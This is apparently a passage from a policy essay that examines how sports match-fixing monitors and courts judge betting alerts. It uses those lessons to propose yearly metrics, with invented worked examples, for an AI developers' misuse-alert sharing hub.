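Between 2024 and 2025, the count barely changed while the number of matches grew by about 15%. If most of the added matches were ones that fixers rarely target, the rate would have fallen without any decline in fixing. An AI developer could produce the same effect by dividing its misuse cases by a fast-growing number of users.

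Sportradar's claims about better technology need similar care. The number of suspicious matches it identified using AI rose from 436 to 682, which it attributes partly to greater precision. But a count of detections doesn't measure precision, and the rise followed a much larger fall from 977 in 2023. Sportradar may have changed what it counts as an AI detection. In cricket, suspicious matches rose from 16 to 59. Sportradar attributes this to both the growth of short-format competitions and its improved system, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

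In January 2025, Sportradar opened a platform on which operators exchange information about suspected fixes in real time, and it says this led to a 36% rise in "confirmed suspicious activity". This is encouraging, because more exchange among operators should produce more confirmations. However, Sportradar doesn't give the numbers behind the percentage or say who confirmed the activity. It also upgraded its detection system that year, which may explain part of the rise.

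### Tests by outsiders

In 2015, Sportradar and UEFA asked the economist David Forrest and the statistician Ian McHale to examine the system that monitored football betting, according to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*. A statistical model calculates the chances of different outcomes from the score, the time left and the strength of the teams, and the system compares them with the odds on offer around the world. For example, if the model gives a 30% chance of another goal and the odds imply 60%, something other than the play may be moving the market. Analysts then look for an innocent reason and judge how likely a fix is (Forrest and McHale, 2019, *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport*).

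UEFA concluded from the evaluation that this evidence was reliable enough to support sanctions. The evaluation is a real endorsement from two specialists, but the company under review and its client had requested it, and McHale's later chapter, *The Use of Forensic Statistics to Identify Corruption in Sport*, lists it as a commissioned report. The university's account gives no rate of false alarms or missed fixes. Experts can check whether a method is sound by studying how it works, but they need a set of known fixes to estimate what share of fixes it detects.

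The 2018 Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis surveyed about 3,200 professional players, and 464 of them (14.5%) said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing. The review found a serious problem at the lower levels of the sport. A survey doesn't depend on betting data, so it can reveal fixes that no monitor noticed. But the result can't be turned into a number of fixed matches, because several players may have known about the same fix, and those who took part in one had good reason not to say so.

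*Analysis of patterns and trends in competition manipulation in sport global data* (Lavallee, Braekeveld and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers working with INTERPOL, counted investigations and sanctions instead of alerts. It found 503 investigations and 653 sanctions worldwide between 2018 and 2023, with annual sanctions rising from 83 to 129. The sources were press releases, specialist websites and news alerts in English, French and Spanish, so the study will have missed cases that received little coverage or appeared only in other languages. The rise shows that authorities are punishing more people, or at least announcing it more often, but these counts can't establish what share of fixers they catch.

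### Betting reports in court

Sports courts test betting evidence more thoroughly than most reviews do, because the accused can challenge it. In 2016, the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld UEFA's exclusion of the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the Champions League, the first case in which UEFA successfully used betting analysis as its main evidence. The court adopted the "unrebutted findings" of Forrest and McHale, meaning the club had not managed to refute them. A better-funded opponent might bring its own statisticians to challenge such findings.

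McHale also gave evidence in the Lamptey case. FIFA had the World Cup qualifier replayed after the court's decision, and Senegal reversed the result and reached the tournament.

In the Skënderbeu case, the court said that betting statistics alone don't prove a fix, so the University of Liverpool goes too far in concluding that betting evidence is now sufficient. When UEFA later banned the club for ten years, it also cited an "extremely questionable defensive performance" and links between club officials and betting companies, according to KSL's *Court upholds Albanian club's 10-year UEFA ban for fixing*. Some of the most detailed accounts of these rulings come from the winning side. The university employed the experts, and García, who reviewed the 2016 decision in *UEFA's betting fraud detection system*, had been UEFA's main lawyer in the case.

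Skënderbeu did win one appeal, against separate sanctions from the Albanian football association. The court set the sanctions aside because the association's rules provided no proper legal basis for them. It stressed that it was not doing so because the evidence was unreliable, and it called the monitoring reports valuable, according to *Decision of the CAS in the case KF Skënderbeu v Albanian FA*. An AI hub should therefore record why a decision was reversed, since a user who gets an account back because a developer broke its own appeal rules may still have done something wrong.

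Court victories are also weak evidence about ordinary alerts, since sports bodies prosecute only their strongest cases. Winning can take years. UEFA's monitoring first flagged Skënderbeu's matches in 2010, and the ten-year ban came in 2018.

### American cases and what the monitors missed

Three recent American cases show where an alert system can lose time.

| | Jontay Porter, basketball | Terry Rozier, basketball | Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, baseball |
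|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious bets | 26 January 2024 | 23 March 2023 | May 2023, according to prosecutors |
| Alert | After a game on 20 March 2024 | The same day | By early July 2025 |
| League's response | Life ban in April 2024 | An investigation that found no violation | Paid leave for both players in July 2025 |
| Criminal case | Guilty plea in July 2024 | Charges in October 2025 | Charges in November 2025 |

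Porter left the January game after about four minutes, so people who had bet on him to fall short of his usual statistics won. The next day, the operator DraftKings reported, as betting news, that one of these bets had been the most profitable NBA player bet of the evening for its customers. In March, Porter left another game after three minutes. A bettor had staked $80,000 to win $1.1 million. The operator froze the bet, and operators and a monitor told the NBA. The league acted within a month, but the January signal had already been public for almost eight weeks when the March game was played.

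The alert in Rozier's case worked, but the NBA's investigation failed. Operators stopped taking bets on his performance on the day of the game, and a monitor sent out a warning. Rozier cooperated with the NBA, which found too little evidence to act. Federal prosecutors, who can demand phone and bank records, charged him 31 months after the game, and he pleaded not guilty. Anyone recording the alert's outcome in 2023 from the NBA's finding would have counted it as a false alarm.

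In the baseball case, which concerns single pitches, prosecutors say Clase agreed to throw certain pitches in a way that let bettors win at least $400,000 over about two years. A monitor flagged two pitches by his teammate Ortiz on 15 and 27 June 2025, and Ortiz was on leave by 3 July. Both players pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, the system reacted to Ortiz within days after missing Clase for about two years. Bets on single pitches are too small to move the odds on the game.

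A fourth case allows a rough test of recall. In January 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over a scheme to fix college basketball games, alleging that 39 players on more than 17 teams had fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games over two seasons. Sportradar reported three suspicious basketball matches in all of North and Central America in 2024 and ten in 2025. Even if all 13 were among the games in the indictment, they would make up less than half of them. The comparison is imperfect, because the charges include failed attempts and Sportradar doesn't monitor every competition equally, but it suggests low recall, which a monitor's own totals can't show.

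Two of the alleged fixers in the college case also faced charges in the NBA case. A system that links accounts is more likely to find people who move between leagues than one that starts from individual games. Punishment was also slow in the college case, where the first two student athletes to be sentenced received jail terms in November 2026 (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Two ex-college hoops players receive jail time for role in point shaving*).

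### What the Frontier Model Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum has used its members' exchange to produce useful guidance and test datasets for questions about biology and hacking that could serve honest or harmful purposes. It reports safety improvements but not how many alerts its members sent, how many received a reply, or how many weaknesses members fixed because of a warning.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of a jailbreak could help attackers, and a count for each member could embarrass those that report honestly. An annual total would reveal neither, and Lantern already publishes such totals.

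Malta's regulator offers a simple model for reporting progress because its figures account for every alert, including unfinished ones. It shared 49 alerts in the third quarter of 2025, according to iGaming Capital's *Football and tennis dominate suspicious betting cases MGA Q3 2025 report shows*. It had sent sports bodies reports with betting data on 13 of them, was still preparing reports on nine, and had found that 27 needed no report.

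### Measures for an AI hub

The table proposes what an AI hub should publish once a year, with distillation counted separately from other misuse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Questions, formal alerts and linked cases, each counted separately | It rises when new members join |
| Reply time | The median and the slowest tenth, with missing replies shown | A member can reply quickly without searching |
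| Corroboration rate | Alerts that another member's earlier records support, divided by alerts that another member was able to check | A member may repeat what it read in the alert |
| Outcomes | Confirmed, cleared and unresolved alerts, grouped by the year the hub sent them | Members may treat a closed account as proof |
| Reversals | Overturned decisions, with the reason for each | Few users may know that they can appeal |
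| New information | Alerts that told the recipient something it didn't know, divided by alerts received | Recipients may exaggerate what they already knew |
| Recall | Planted test cases that the system caught, divided by all planted cases | Easy tests produce high scores |

The definition of "confirmed" matters most. A developer's decision to close an account shows only that the developer believed the alert. Before counting an alert as confirmed, the hub could require that an outside reviewer had seen evidence in the developer's own records, or that a court or regulator had reached the same conclusion. "Cleared" should mean that someone found an innocent explanation. If the investigators found too little evidence to decide, as the NBA did with Rozier, the alert should stay unresolved.

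The share of alerts that contain information new to the recipient is the closest measure of whether sharing helps. When a member receives an alert about a jailbreak, its staff could record whether their model had the weakness and whether they knew about it before reading the details. If recipients had already found what 80 of 100 alerts describe, the hub may still save them some time, but most of the protection comes from their own work.

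Measuring recall requires deliberate tests. An auditor could open accounts at several developers and simulate misuse against harmless targets, such as a fake company with its own website. The auditor would give the hub's director a sealed list of the test accounts, so that nobody sends a fictional case to the police. These tests would also cover the steps before an alert, whereas the earlier proposal to plant test accounts with members checks only whether members search properly after one.

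### Following one year's alerts

Suppose the hub sends 200 formal alerts in 2027 and reports on the same 200 every year. All the numbers here are invented.

| Alerts sent in 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Cleared | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Unresolved | 150 | 70 | 30 |
| Confirmed share of resolved alerts | 40% | 54% | 53% |
| Lowest and highest possible precision | 10% to 85% | 35% to 70% | 45% to 60% |

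In the last row, the low end of each range is the hub's precision if every unresolved alert is false, and the high end is its precision if every one is correct. At the end of 2027, the range is so wide that the hub can conclude almost nothing about its precision. Two years later, the range is narrow enough to conclude that roughly half of the alerts were correct. If appeals in 2030 overturn six of the confirmed cases because the users were innocent, the range falls to between 42% and 57%.

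Now suppose the hub had copied the style of the betting reports. In 2029, it sends 400 new alerts and confirms 110 cases, 20 from 2027, 60 from 2028 and 30 from 2029. Dividing 110 by 400 gives 28%, which makes the hub look about half as accurate as it is. The figure is too low because the hub is growing and most of the 400 new alerts have not had time to produce an outcome.

Other members could check 120 of the 200 alerts from 2027, because they had a matching customer or relevant records. They found independent support for 60 of those 120, so the corroboration rate is 50%. Measured against all 200 alerts, it would be 30%. If a hub published only the lower figure, its alerts would seem worse whenever its members had few customers in common.

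To estimate recall, the auditor plants 40 test cases during the year, each with accounts at two or more developers.

| Stage | Test cases left |
|---|---|
| Auditor plants the case | 40 |
| A developer's detector flags it | 28 |
| A reviewer sends an alert | 21 |
| Another developer finds its matching account | 18 |

The system catches 18 of 40 test cases, or 45%. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The results by stage are more useful than the total. Of the 22 missed cases, 12 failed at detection, seven at review and three at the search, so the members should improve their detectors before spending money on faster messaging.

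Real attackers may be harder to catch than auditors, so the hub should also be tested against cases that were discovered without its help. Suppose police, victims and outside researchers uncover 25 cases of misuse from 2027, and the hub had already sent alerts about five of them. That suggests a recall of 20%, less than half the recall in the planted tests, so the auditor should make the next tests harder.

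The same overlap gives a rough estimate of how much misuse there was. If the 84 cases still confirmed after appeals are about 20% of the total, there were about 420. This assumes that the outside cases are typical, which is doubtful, because victims notice a theft sooner than a slow influence campaign. The estimate also rests on very few cases: an overlap of three would make it 700, and an overlap of eight would make it about 260. The hub should publish the whole range, along with the overlap of five and the total of 25 outside cases, so that readers can see how little evidence supports the estimate.
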